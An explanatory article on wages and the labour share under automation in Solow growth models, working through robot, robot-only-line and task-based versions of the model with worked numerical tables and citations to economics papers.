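# Wages and the labour share during rapid automation in the Solow growth model

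## What does the Solow model say about wages, and how does automation enter it?

The Solow growth model is economists' standard account of how a country's output depends on its workers, capital and technology. When economists add machines that can do workers' jobs, output rises, but in many versions of the model the wage falls, sometimes below its level before the machines arrived.

Capital here means equipment, buildings, computers and robots, not money. The American economist Robert Solow introduced the model in 1956, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, to challenge an older theory by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. Harrod and Domar assumed that each unit of output needs fixed amounts of capital and labour. If capital grows a little too slowly for the workforce, some workers have nothing to work with and their wage drops to zero. Solow let firms use more capital and less labour,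 or the reverse, as their prices change, and the wage adjusts until everyone has a job. Because nobody in the model is unemployed, any harm that automation does to workers shows up in their pay.

### Output, saving and the steady state

Write Y for a year's output, K for the stock of capital and L for the number of workers. The usual form of the model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

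where α is a number between 0 and 1. One percent more capital raises output by α percent, and one percent more labour raises it by 1−α percent. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output, a property called constant returns to scale. Adding capital alone brings less and less. With α = 1/3, a worker with eight times as much capital produces only twice as much.

Households save a constant fraction s of output Y, and their saving becomes new capital. A fraction δ of the capital stock K wears out each year, so the stock changes by sY − δK. While capital is scarce, saving exceeds wear and the stock grows. Wear rises in proportion to the stock, but output and saving rise more slowly, so wear eventually catches up with saving. In this steady state, sY = δK and the ratio of capital to yearly output is s/δ.

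With α = 1/3, δ = 5% and s = 20%, capital in the steady state is worth four years of output, somewhat above the ratio of about three that *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) gives for the United States. Each worker has 8 units of capital and produces 2 units of output a year (the units are arbitrary, so only the ratios between the numbers matter). An economy that starts with more or less capital than this moves slowly toward that level. Near the steady state the gap closes by about (1−α)δ, or 3.3%, a year, so halving it takes about 21 years. Solow's own version has a growing workforce and counts output after depreciation, so the growth rate of the workforce takes the place of δ, but the algebra is the same.

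Without technical progress, output per worker stops growing once the economy reaches the steady state. For growth to last, total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, must keep rising. If productivity grows at a rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1−α), because households save part of the extra output and this adds to capital. With α = 1/3, productivity growth of 1% a year gives 1.5% growth in output per worker, and the wage grows at the same rate.

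### What sets the wage

Suppose a country with 100 workers and 800 units of capital produces 200 units of output. If one more worker joins and shares the same capital, output rises to about 201.33. The extra 1.33 is the marginal product of labour, and competition between firms drives the wage to that amount. If the wage were lower, some firm would gain by hiring another person and would bid the wage up. If it were higher, firms would do better with fewer people. Likewise, the rental rate, which is what a unit of capital earns in a year before depreciation, equals the extra output from one more unit of capital, here one twelfth, or 8.3%.

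The average worker thus produces 2 units and is paid 1.33. Together, the workers receive 133 units and the owners of capital 67, which adds up to the full 200. With constant returns to scale, these payments always equal total output.

The wage is w = (1−α)Y/L, so the labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers, is 1−α, or two thirds. It does not depend on K. If capital per worker doubles, the wage also doubles relative to the rental rate, so the split of income between workers and capital owners stays the same. Two thirds was also close to the American figure a generation ago. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite official data in which the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019.

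The relation

wage = labour share × output per worker

holds by definition, in any economy. It makes clear why a falling labour share does not settle what happens to pay. A drop from 67.8% to 58.4% would by itself cut the wage by 14%, and a 16% rise in output per worker is enough to make up for it.

Solow's 1956 article already includes a case in which the wage rises while the labour share falls. Besides the Cobb-Douglas form, it works through the production function Y = (a√K + √L)², in which a measures how useful capital is. Capital and labour replace each other more readily here than in the Cobb-Douglas form, and people can produce something without capital. With k for capital per worker, the wage is a√k + 1 and the labour share is 1/(a√k + 1), so a rise in k raises the wage and lowers the labour share. If people save enough, k grows without limit, and the labour share shrinks towards zero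 while the wage keeps rising.

### The wage and the rental rate together

How far the wage can fall depends on what happens to the rental rate. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, derives the link in a few lines. Start from the statement that all income goes either to capital or to labour, Y = RK + wL, with R for the rental rate. In terms of growth rates this becomes

growth of Y = capital share × (growth of R + growth of K) + labour share × (growth of w + growth of L)

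Now move the growth of the quantities K and L to the left-hand side. What remains there is the part of output growth that the growth of inputs does not account for, which is the growth of total factor productivity. Hence

(labour share × wage growth) + (capital share × rental rate growth) = growth of total factor productivity

With a labour share of two thirds and a capital share of one third, wage growth equals 1.5 times productivity growth minus half the growth of the rental rate. If productivity rises by 1% and the rental rate does not change, the wage rises by 1.5%. With the same productivity gain, the wage falls only if the rental rate rises by more than 3%. So new technology that does not make the economy less productive can lower the average wage only if capital becomes markedly more profitable.

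A sudden doubling of the workforce is the simplest case. Productivity has not changed, so the right-hand side is zero. Capital per worker drops from 8 to 4, output rises by 59%, the wage falls by 21% and the rental rate rises by 59%. Saving has jumped with output but wear has not, so capital accumulates rapidly while the return is high, and over the following decades the wage climbs back to its original level. Much of the argument about automation concerns whether a rapid increase in robots resembles this increase in workers.

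Barro stresses that the derivation makes no assumption about the form of the production function or about whether workers and capital receive their marginal products. It does require all income to go to one or the other. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, describe ways this can fail. New technology might let firms raise their prices further above cost, or robots might need some rare earth whose owners collect the gains. In either case a third party takes a share, and the wage can fall without any rise in the rental rate.

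The identity is also hard to apply to real economies because nobody observes the rental rate directly. Barro recounts the dispute over Singapore, where the national accounts implied a steep fall in the rental rate and productivity growth of around zero. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh instead used returns on financial markets, which had been fairly stable, and estimated productivity growth of 2.2% a year.

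In the Solow model, automation can raise the rental rate permanently because households save the same 20% of income whatever capital earns. This fixes Y/K at one quarter in the steady state. The rental rate equals the capital share times Y/K, so if automation doubles the capital share, the long-run rental rate doubles too. Caselli and Manning instead assume a constant interest rate, meaning that people will supply any amount of capital at that return. The rental rate then cannot rise and, in their model with one good and one kind of worker, every improvement in technology raises the wage. They grant that the wage could fall if the interest rate rose, but see no clear reason why technology should raise it. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models households that occasionally lose their wealth. People there supply more capital only at a higher return, so automation raises the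 return permanently and wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run. Moll and colleagues regard this as "a more natural and less extreme starting point" than unlimited supply at one price. Solow's constant saving rate is cruder than either assumption, but it also lets automation raise the return to capital permanently.

### Three ways to write automation into the model

Better machinery raises wages in the basic model. Making every machine twice as productive has the same effect as doubling the amount of capital. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the wage immediately rises by 26% and the labour share stays at two thirds. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that with constant returns to scale this kind of progress always raises the wage, however easily capital and labour replace each other. Progress that makes workers more productive also raises it, unless the two inputs are much poorer substitutes than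 most estimates indicate. For the wage to fall, capital has to take over work that only people could do before. Economists have added this to the production function in three main ways.

One way to model automation is to raise the exponent α. The idea goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones put it in its simplest form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Output combines many tasks, each performed by labour until it is automated and by capital afterwards, and α is the total weight of the automated tasks. The labour share is 1 − α, so in this version it falls by the weight of the tasks that workers lose. If there are three tasks of equal weight and one is automated, α is 1/3. When a second is automated, α rises to 2/3 and the labour share falls from two thirds to one third.

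The wage then holds steady only if output per worker doubles, which depends on how good the machines are. The exponent alone doesn't show this. Acemoglu and Restrepo derive the changing exponent as a special case of a fuller model of tasks, in which the gain in output from automating a task depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Their formula implies that, with a third of tasks already automated, automating the next one lowers the wage at first, before more capital has built up, unless the machine does the task for less than about 22% of what a worker costs. After that, the wage depends on what Korinek and Suh (2024) describe in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

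Long-run growth is g/(1−α), so with productivity growth of 1% a year, raising the capital exponent α from one third to two thirds would raise growth from 1.5% to 3%. Aghion and colleagues point out that in this model two centuries of automation should have produced ever faster growth and an ever larger capital share, but both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. They and others address this by adding new tasks for people to the model, or by making tasks poor substitutes for one another, so that the work still left to people becomes relatively expensive.

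Another way is to treat robots as additional workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write

Y = A(zK)^α (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α)

A is total factor productivity, z is the fraction of capital that is ordinary equipment, and the rest of capital is robots. Each unit of robot capital does the work of θ people. Robots and people are perfect substitutes, but both need equipment to work with. With α = 1/3, robots and people together earn two thirds of income, and people receive a part of that in proportion to the work they do. If robots do as much work as people, the labour share is one third, and it goes to zero as robots come to vastly outnumber workers. The wage falls if robots improve quickly enough relative to the rest of the economy, which here means that θ grows more than three times as fast as A.

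The remaining possibility is a separate production line that needs no people at all. Trammell and Korinek set it beside the ordinary economy:

Y = A(1−z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

A now measures the output of a unit of capital in the robot-only line, and B is the productivity of labour. Investors put capital wherever it earns most. As long as A is below the ordinary rental rate of 8.3%, nobody uses the new line. Once A exceeds that rate, capital leaves the workers' side of the economy until the return there has risen to A. Workers are no less able than before, but each has less equipment, so their marginal product falls. The labour share falls too, because income from the robot-only line goes entirely to the owners of capital.

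The table works this out for a technology that brings A to one sixth, twice the old rental rate, with B equal to 1.

| | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Rental rate | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new line | 8.0 | 2.00 | 8.3% | 1.33 | 67% |
| Just after capital has moved | 8.0 | 2.28 | 16.7% | 0.94 | 41% |
| New steady state | 11.3 | 2.83 | 16.7% | 0.94 | 33% |

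Output rises by 14% immediately and by 41% in the end, while the wage falls by 29% and stays there. The wage does not recover because all additional capital goes into the robot-only line, where it does nothing for workers. When the workforce doubled, by contrast, new capital went to the workers and brought the wage back. The labour share stays above zero at these values because the capital stock stops growing at 11.3, where saving only just replaces worn-out capital. The share would fall to zero if A reached 25%, because saving a fifth of the robot-only line's output would then cover that line's own wear, and the capital stock could grow without end.

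The effect of automation on wages depends largely on which equation is used to model it. If robots work on a separate production line, workers have less equipment as soon as it opens. If robots join the workforce, they compete with people but also need equipment, so part of any new investment still goes into tools that both use. If automation raises the exponent on capital, capital becomes useful in more places, and the wage need not fall at all if the new machines are cheap enough.

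### Lower than before, or lower than otherwise

"Automation lowers wages" can mean that the real wage falls below its level just before the technology arrived, the pre-automation wage, or that it is lower than it would have been without the technology, though possibly still rising. These two comparison wages are the same when wages do not otherwise grow, as in the table above, but can be far apart when they do.

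In the model with a robot-only line, once the line is in use, the wage grows at the rate at which labour's productivity B improves, minus half the rate at which A improves. If B grows by 1.5% a year, which is also how fast the wage would have grown without robots, and A grows by 2%, the wage rises by 0.5% a year. After twenty years it is 10% above its pre-automation level but 18% below where it would have been without robots. If A grew by more than 3% a year, the wage would also fall below its pre-automation level.

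Papers on automation and wages make different comparisons, so their results do not all answer the same question. Caselli and Manning compare steady states of economies without growth, one with better technology than the other, and leave out the transition. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, compare against a path on which growth does not accelerate. Output in 2040 is 4% higher in their simulation than on that path, but this figure does not measure how workers fare. Moll and colleagues make a stronger claim about displaced workers, whose wages in their model can fall in absolute terms as well as relative to other people's. A fall below the pre-automation wage is harder to obtain, because productivity growth that would have happened anyway raises wages every year, but people would notice it without economic analysis.

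## What happens to wages when machines can do everything workers do?

Under full automation, machines can do every task that workers do. The Solow model can represent this as robots that add to the workforce or as a production line that needs no people. In both cases the wage falls as soon as the machines are good enough for firms to want them.

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, Summers (2014) used a single equation to model robots that can do workers' jobs. Output cannot fall, because firms can always leave the robots unused. But the wage does fall, because some of the capital stops being equipment that helps workers and starts doing their jobs instead. As a student in the early 1970s, Summers had learned that only people who did not understand economics feared automation, but by the time of this lecture he was no longer so sure. He thought that some kinds of workers might end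 up unable to earn enough to live on.

### Solving the robot model

Call the stock of equipment E and the stock of robots M. Together they make up the whole capital stock K. Each unit of robots does the work of b people (the θ of the earlier robot equation). If total factor productivity stays constant, it can be left out, and output is

Y = E^α (L + bM)^(1−α)

Let N = L + bM stand for all the work that people and robots do together. A firm cannot tell a person's hour of work from a robot's, so both add the same amount to output, which is the wage:

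w = (1−α)(E/N)^α

A unit of robots does the work of b people and therefore earns bw. A unit of equipment earns α(E/N)^(α−1). Owners convert equipment into robots as long as robots earn more, and stop when the two returns are equal. Setting them equal gives

E/N = α / ((1−α)b)

and putting this into the wage equation gives

w = (1−α) [α / ((1−α)b)]^α

Neither the amount of capital nor the number of workers appears in this formula. In the ordinary Solow model, doubling capital per worker raises wages by 26%. Once robots are in use, extra capital does not raise the wage, because owners divide it between equipment and robots in the same proportion as before. If half of the workforce retired, pay for the rest would rise in the ordinary model, at least for a while. Here, robots would take over the missing work and the wage would stay the same.

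Wages stay above zero even when robots can do everything workers do. A worker earns R/b, the same as the robots that could replace them, because each unit of capital in those robots could earn R elsewhere. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same conclusion for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and people earn the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

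### How far the wage falls

Firms want robots only if a robot costs less per year than the worker it replaces. In the economy from the earlier examples, with α = 1/3 and 8 units of capital per worker, the wage is 1.33 and the rental rate is 8.3%. Hiring a worker for a year therefore costs as much as renting 16 units of capital, so robots break even when 16 units of them do the work of one person, which is a robot productivity of b = 1/16. Buying 16 units of capital costs twelve years of wages, so a robot that can replace one person is worth having if its price is lower than that.

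Let x be the actual productivity of robots divided by the break-even productivity. If x is 2, the robot that replaces one person costs six years' wages, and if x is 8, it costs eighteen months' wages. Before any new capital builds up, the formulas above reduce to

- wage = old wage × x^(−α)
- rental rate = old rental rate × x^(1−α)
- labour share = 1 / (1 + xα/(1−α))

For any x above 1, the wage is lower than before, and so is the labour share. With robots in use, the rental rate is b times the wage, so the ratio of the rental rate to the wage has risen x-fold. The numbers of workers and units of capital have not changed yet, so the ratio of capital income to labour income has also risen x-fold, from one half to x/2.

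When x = 8, firms turn 4.67 of each worker's 8 units of capital into robots, which do the work of 2.33 people. The remaining 3.33 units of equipment are shared among 3.33 workers, one human and the rest robotic, so each has 1 unit to work with instead of 8. Output per worker, human or robotic, drops from 2 to 1, and the wage drops from 1.33 to 0.67. Total output per person rises 67%, from 2 to 3.33, because there is much more labour. The rental rate quadruples, from 8.3% to 33.3%. Capital owners' income rises from 0.67 to 2.67 per person, and the labour share falls from 67% to 20%.

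The table repeats the calculation for other values of x. The last two columns show where the economy ends up after capital has had time to build up, if households keep saving 20% of income and 5% of capital wears out each year.

| x | Price of a robot that replaces one person, in years of the old wage | Wage | Rental rate | Output at first | Labour share at first | Output in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
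|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (break-even) | 12 | no change | 8.3% | no change | 66.7% | no change | 66.7% |
| 1.1 | 10.9 | −3% | 8.9% | +0.1% | 64.5% | +0.2% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 6 | −21% | 13.2% | +6% | 50.0% | +12% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 3 | −37% | 21.0% | +26% | 33.3% | +162% | 16.0% |
| 8 | 1.5 | −50% | 33.3% | +67% | 20.0% | grows without limit | falls to zero |

Robots that are only slightly better than break-even harm workers the most relative to what the economy gains. With x = 1.1, the economy gains 0.1% but the wage falls by 3%, so almost all of what the owners of capital gain is a transfer from workers. The productivity gain is tiny because a robot that costs almost as much as a worker saves little, but firms still install enough robots to spread the equipment more thinly. With x = 8, the owners gain three times as much as the workers lose.

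The sizes of these changes depend on the Cobb-Douglas form, but their direction does not. Hoon's *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (2019) allows any production function with constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to equipment. In that model, too, the wage drops when robots arrive and stays down even as total wealth grows.

### When capital keeps growing

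In the ordinary Solow model, saving alone cannot keep output per worker growing. Robots remove that limit. When capital grows, firms build more robots along with more equipment, and the return stays at R however much capital there is. Output is simply

Y = wL + RK

with w and R both constant. Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura, in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, obtain the same straight-line relationship in a Solow model in which firms automate tasks as capital accumulates. Their economy can keep growing without any technological progress, while the wage and the rental rate remain constant.

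As with the robot-only line in the earlier table, capital grows forever once the rental rate exceeds δ/s, or 25%, which is three times the old rental rate of 8.3%. Since the rental rate rises by a factor of x^(2/3), x must exceed 3^(3/2), or about 5.2. At that threshold the wage is 1/√3 of its old level, so in this model wages fall by at least 42% in an economy that grows forever on robots alone.

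The threshold depends only on α, not on the saving rate. Households that save more need a smaller return to keep capital growing, but they have already accumulated more capital, so the return starts lower. If α is 0.4, which is closer to recent American data, the threshold is an x of about 4.6 and the wage cut is at least 46%.

With x = 8, output grows by 2.7% a year at first and by 1.7% a year in the very long run. After twenty years, output per worker is 2.7 times its level before the robots, and the labour share is 12%. After fifty years, output per worker is 5.1 times its old level, and the labour share is 6.5%. The wage stays at half its old level throughout. If x is below 5.2, saving eventually only just offsets depreciation, and the labour share settles at 1 − αx^(1−α), shown in the last column of the table.

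How much growth follows depends on how people save. Solow's households save a fixed share of income, while Hoon's plan ahead forever and save more whenever capital earns more than the fixed rate at which they discount the future. Before robots arrive, capital earns exactly that rate after depreciation, so the economy does not grow. Any robot worth adopting pushes the return above it, and from then on consumption grows without end and the human labour share tends to zero. With the numbers used here, even x = 1.1 would be enough, though consumption would grow by only 0.5% a year. With x = 8, Hoon's rule gives growth of 25% a year, and households would eventually save nine tenths of all income. Solow's rule, with a saving rate of 20%, gives growth of 1.7%. Few people would take either figure as a forecast, but the wage falls by half under both rules, because saving does not enter the wage formula.

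### A production line without workers

The other kind of full automation is the robot-only line, where each unit of capital produces A units of output a year. With E again for the workers' equipment, output is

Y = A(K − E) + E^α L^(1−α)

Once A is above the old rental rate, capital leaves the workers until their remaining equipment also earns A:

α(E/L)^(α−1) = A

The wage is (1−α)(E/L)^α, so the two equations together give

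w = (1−α)(α/A)^(α/(1−α))

*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018) also puts robot-only firms beside ordinary firms, and again the wage does not depend on how much capital there is. Young people in the model save part of their wages, old people live on their savings, and all capital wears out within a generation, so a lower wage means less capital for the next generation. The wage still depends only on how productive the robots are, because any lost capital comes out of the robot-only firms and workers keep the same small amount of equipment.

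The two models obey the same rule. In both, the wage and the rental rate depend on how much equipment each worker has. If that amount falls, the wage falls with the power α and the rental rate rises with the power 1−α. Hence

wage / old wage = (rental rate / old rental rate)^(−α/(1−α))

With α = 1/3, the exponent is −1/2. If the rental rate doubles, the wage falls by 29%, and if it quadruples, the wage falls by half. The effect is the same whether the rental rate rose because robots joined the workforce or because a new line opened. In either case, a firm that employs people has to pay the higher rental rate for its equipment, which leaves less for its workers.

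The match extends to output and the labour share. Suppose that A is 33.3%, the rental rate with robots when x = 8. For each worker, 7 of the 8 units of capital then move to the robot-only line and 1 stays. Output is 3.33 and the labour share is 20%, exactly as before, because robots and the equipment they use form a production line without people. With x = 8, there were 4.67 units of robots per person using 2.33 units of equipment, which makes 7 units in all.

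Trammell and Korinek call this kind of technology "labor-depleting", because better robots affect workers as if the workers themselves had become less productive. Wages can fall towards zero this way. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell explains that if A keeps rising, the equipment left to workers shrinks towards zero, however much total capital grows, because only the most essential tools are still worth giving them. If a unit of capital on the robot-only line produced its own value in a year, the wage would be 71% below its old level.

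More or better capital need not raise wages if capital has several uses and improves fastest in one that does not help workers. Trammell says economists tend to miss this because they reason that capital and labour are at least slightly complementary, so more or better capital must raise wages. That reasoning holds when there is one kind of capital.

### Could workers keep their capital apart?

If workers lose because capital leaves them, it seems they could protect themselves by walling off part of the economy and working as they did before. Restrepo turns this idea into a proof that, under certain conditions, total wages cannot fall. If a small group of workers produced without the new technology, constant returns to scale would let them produce as much per person as everyone did before. A competitive economy already maximizes output, so moving these workers out of the main economy cannot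 raise total output. Their wage in the main economy equals what they add to its output, so it must be at least as much as they could produce on their own.

Restrepo's proof requires human skill and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. The old economy in the proof has no machines, so the walled-off workers need only their own skills. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for other inputs, and in the models above it has to compete for equipment. A worker with the old 8 units of equipment produces 2 units of output a year. At the new rental rate of 33.3%, that equipment costs 2.67 a year, so the worker would lose 0.67. The worker does best by renting 1 unit, producing 1 and keeping 0.67, which is the wage in the main economy.

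A wall would raise wages only if the capital stayed inside it, where it would earn a quarter of what it could earn outside. The owners would keep it there only if they were workers themselves or a law stopped them from moving it. Even workers who own their capital would earn more without the wall. If each owns the average 8 units, they earn 2 a year inside the wall from work and capital together. Outside, they earn 0.67 from work and 2.67 from capital, or 3.33 in all.

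Whether a worker loses depends on how much capital that worker owns. With x = 8, someone who owns a third of the average amount neither gains nor loses, because the higher return on 2.67 units of capital makes up for the lower wage. Anyone with more than that is better off on the first day. If robots are only twice as productive as break-even, a worker needs 70% of the average to avoid a loss, and with x = 1.1 it takes 95%. A small minority holds a large part of all wealth, so most people in most countries own far less than the average, and in the model they lose.

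### What the result depends on

The result depends heavily on several assumptions. The first is that a firm can turn a lathe or an office building into robots overnight. Hoon also assumes this and calls such capital malleable. If firms cannot convert their existing capital, the wage falls over years rather than at once, as old equipment wears out and new saving goes into robots.

It also matters that the robots arrive suddenly and are already well past break-even. Trammell and Korinek note that robots can become profitable without improving, because workers become more expensive. Suppose a robot costs 12 units of capital for each worker it can replace, and a country has 4 units of capital per worker and is growing towards a steady state of 8. Robots are too expensive at first, and the wage rises from 1.06 to 1.21 as capital per worker rises to 6. A robot then costs the same as a worker, so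 firms begin to build robots and the wage stops rising. It never falls, but it stays below the 1.33 that workers would have earned without robots. *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* quotes Atkinson and Bourguignon making the same argument: wages rise with capital until replacing workers becomes profitable, and after that wage-earners gain nothing more.

The wage formula therefore gives an upper limit on wages in a poor country that is still accumulating capital and a lower limit in a rich one. The wage rises towards the formula's value if robots take a lot of capital to build, and drops to it if the capital they require suddenly falls. Trammell compares robots to a growing population. More people do not lower wages in the long run if capital grows along with them, and Trammell takes unchanged wages as the natural starting point for robots too. Wages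 fall when a robot takes little capital to build compared with the equipment that a worker uses, and rise when it takes a lot. In the economy with 8 units of equipment per worker, the wage falls if the robots that replace one person take less than 16 units of capital.

If robots keep improving after firms have adopted them, the wage keeps falling. In the model here, it drops by 21% each time b doubles. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, finds a much steeper fall in a modified Solow model. While computers are too expensive to replace people, wages rise in step with output per head. Once computers replace people, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, which Hanson assumes halves every two years, while economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. The fall is steeper because Hanson holds the interest rate constant, so cheaper machines cannot raise the return to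 capital and the whole fall in their price passes through to wages. Wages can fall this way at a constant interest rate only because Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output.

Without other technical progress, the wage stays at the level set by automation. If total factor productivity grows by 1% a year, the wage also grows by 1%, rather than the 1.5% of the ordinary Solow model, because new capital no longer raises wages.

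The number of workers is also fixed. In reality, some people would stop working if their pay fell by half. This would lower total output and the labour share, but it would not push the wage back up, for the reason given above.

Finally, robots have to be perfect substitutes for people. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats this as an extreme case. In that paper, AI's effect on the wage depends on the elasticity of substitution between people and AI, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative price changes. More AI lowers the wage by spreading equipment over more work, and raises it by making human work scarcer relative to AI work. The wage falls only if the elasticity is greater than 1/α, where α is the capital share, or 3 with the share used here. Yango considers this well above existing estimates and concludes that AI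 raises wages.

This is a reasonable objection for today's technology, but it is weaker for full automation, because the estimates come from machines that can do only some of what people do. If a machine can do everything a worker can, and customers do not care who does the work, the elasticity is infinite by definition. Yango's argument is then a reason to doubt that such machines will come soon, but little evidence of how they would affect wages.

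Even if such machines come, present data cannot show how far the wage would fall. Korinek and Suh fitted a production function to today's economy and then made capital and labour perfect substitutes in it, which gave a low wage. Trammell objects that this result depends on which of the function's other parameters is held fixed as substitution becomes perfect, and that nothing in the data favours one choice over another. A different choice can give any wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed, in discussion, that there was no particular justification for the choice they had made. In the robot model, the unknown is b, which depends on the cost of building a machine that can replace a person. If the machine costs twelve years' pay or more, the wage does not change, and if it costs eighteen months' pay, the wage falls by half.

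## What happens to wages when some tasks still need people?

Before full automation, machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. Capital then helps workers as well as replacing them, because cheap and plentiful machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh model the transition to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. Wages in their model first rise with automation and then fall, and the fall can begin long before all tasks are automated.

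### Tasks and the automation threshold

Korinek and Suh model output as a combination of a very large number of tasks. They rank the tasks by complexity, meaning the amount of computation each one needs. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as computing improves. The fraction of tasks below the threshold is Φ (phi). In those tasks, one unit of capital does the work of one person, and firms have to employ people for the rest.

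The tasks are gross complements, which means that doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. For example, a hospital that doubles its scanners without hiring more nurses treats few extra patients. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another, and here it is below one.

Firms divide capital evenly among the automated tasks, so each gets K/Φ, and divide workers evenly among the rest, so each gets L/(1−Φ). Output is then

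Y = A [Φ^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where A is total factor productivity. Korinek and Suh use σ = 1/2 in their simulations, and the formula then shrinks to

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L)

Labour is scarce as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has workers. This is the case when

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

While labour is scarce, a worker earns more than a unit of capital does. Labour is scarce when the amount of capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to non-automated tasks. That ratio is 1 when half of all tasks are automated, 9 when 90% are, and 99 when 99% are.

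If capital per worker is below this level, the remaining human tasks cannot employ everyone. Some people return to tasks that machines also do, where one more worker adds exactly as much output as one more unit of capital. The wage and the rental rate then both equal A, and output is A(K + L). Whether this happens depends only on capital per worker, not on how easily tasks substitute for one another.

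### Why wages rise and then fall

Let ℓ stand for the number of workers in each human task, L/(1−Φ). If A does not change, the growth rate of the wage in this model is

wage growth = (output growth − growth of ℓ) / σ

Output growth includes the productivity effect. Automating a task gives it to plentiful capital, which makes production cheaper and raises output. The growth of ℓ is the displacement effect. Workers who lose a task crowd into the remaining ones, where each worker's output becomes less valuable.

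Displacement is mild while people still do most tasks. If people do 100 tasks and lose one, each remaining task gains 1% more workers, but if they do only 10 and lose one, each gains 11%. The productivity effect weakens as automation advances, because the same capital is spread over more tasks. It disappears when each automated task has only as much capital as each human task has workers. With a given amount of capital, the wage therefore first rises and then falls as automation advances, while the rental rate rises throughout.

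Korinek and Suh illustrate this with 10 units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, which makes the tasks strong complements. The table gives the values their formula produces when A equals 1.

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 91% |
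| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 0.35 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.72 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9% |

Wages almost triple as the automated fraction of tasks rises from 50% to 80%, and the labour share barely moves. The wage peaks at about 82 or 83% automation, then falls by about 85% as the automated fraction rises by only nine more percentage points. Output grows by a third during this fall, but by the end workers earn what they would earn if no machines existed. Someone extrapolating from wages and the labour share before the peak would not have predicted the fall.

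The drop is much smaller if capital is scarcer and tasks replace each other more easily. With 1 unit of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.5, the wage peaks 46% above its starting point when 29% of tasks are automated, and returns to its starting point at 50%. The wage collapses in the table because strong complementarity first raises it so far.

### The race with capital accumulation

The hump in wages assumes a fixed amount of capital. In reality, automation raises the return to capital, so households invest more, and the extra capital per worker makes the tasks that still need people scarce again.

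Korinek and Suh start their simulations with values that give a labour share of 66%. Machines do 61% of tasks, each worker has 4.6 units of capital, and σ and A are both 0.5. Output is then 2.14 per worker and the wage is 1.40. With this much capital, the wage would peak at 58% automation. The economy therefore starts slightly past the peak, and further automation lowers wages unless capital grows.

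How much capital would have to grow can be worked out. For σ = 1/2, Korinek and Suh's condition for a steady wage becomes

growth of K = [Φ/(1−Φ) + 2 − (K/Φ)/ℓ] × growth of Φ

The first two terms in the brackets come from displacement and grow rapidly as Φ approaches one. The last term, capital per automated task divided by workers per human task, is the productivity effect, which raises wages most when capital is abundant.

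Suppose machines take over the remaining 39% of tasks at an even pace over 20 years. At the start, capital has to grow by 1.9% a year to keep the wage constant. Households already save 21.5% of output to replace worn-out capital, and they would have to save about 26% to achieve this growth as well. If automation took 5 years instead of 20, they would have to save 38%.

These figures apply only at the start. At the 20-year pace, once machines do 90% of tasks, even an economy with 10 units of capital per worker must increase its capital by more than 20% a year to keep wages steady, which means saving 57% of output. The required rate rises without limit as the last human tasks disappear. In this model, therefore, if full automation arrives on a fixed date, no amount of saving can keep wages steady until then.

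### Speed limits in the long run

Capital accumulation may keep up with automation if some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh model this with a distribution of tasks that has no upper limit on complexity, and they assume machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. At 1% a year, people still do 99% of today's human tasks after one year and 37% after a century, and the share never reaches zero.

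Each year's automation then crowds the remaining tasks by that same percentage, so with σ = 1/2

wage growth = 2 × (output growth − automation rate)

In the long run, output cannot grow faster than it would if capital did all the work. Each unit of capital would then produce A, households save a fraction s of that, and a fraction δ of capital wears out, so the limit is sA − δ. With Korinek and Suh's values, A is 0.5, households eventually save 56% of output, and 10% of capital wears out each year, so the limit is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18% a year.

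| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | tends to zero |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | tends to zero |
| 18% | 18% | 0% | tends to zero |
| more than 18% | 18% | wage falls to A and stays there | tends to zero |

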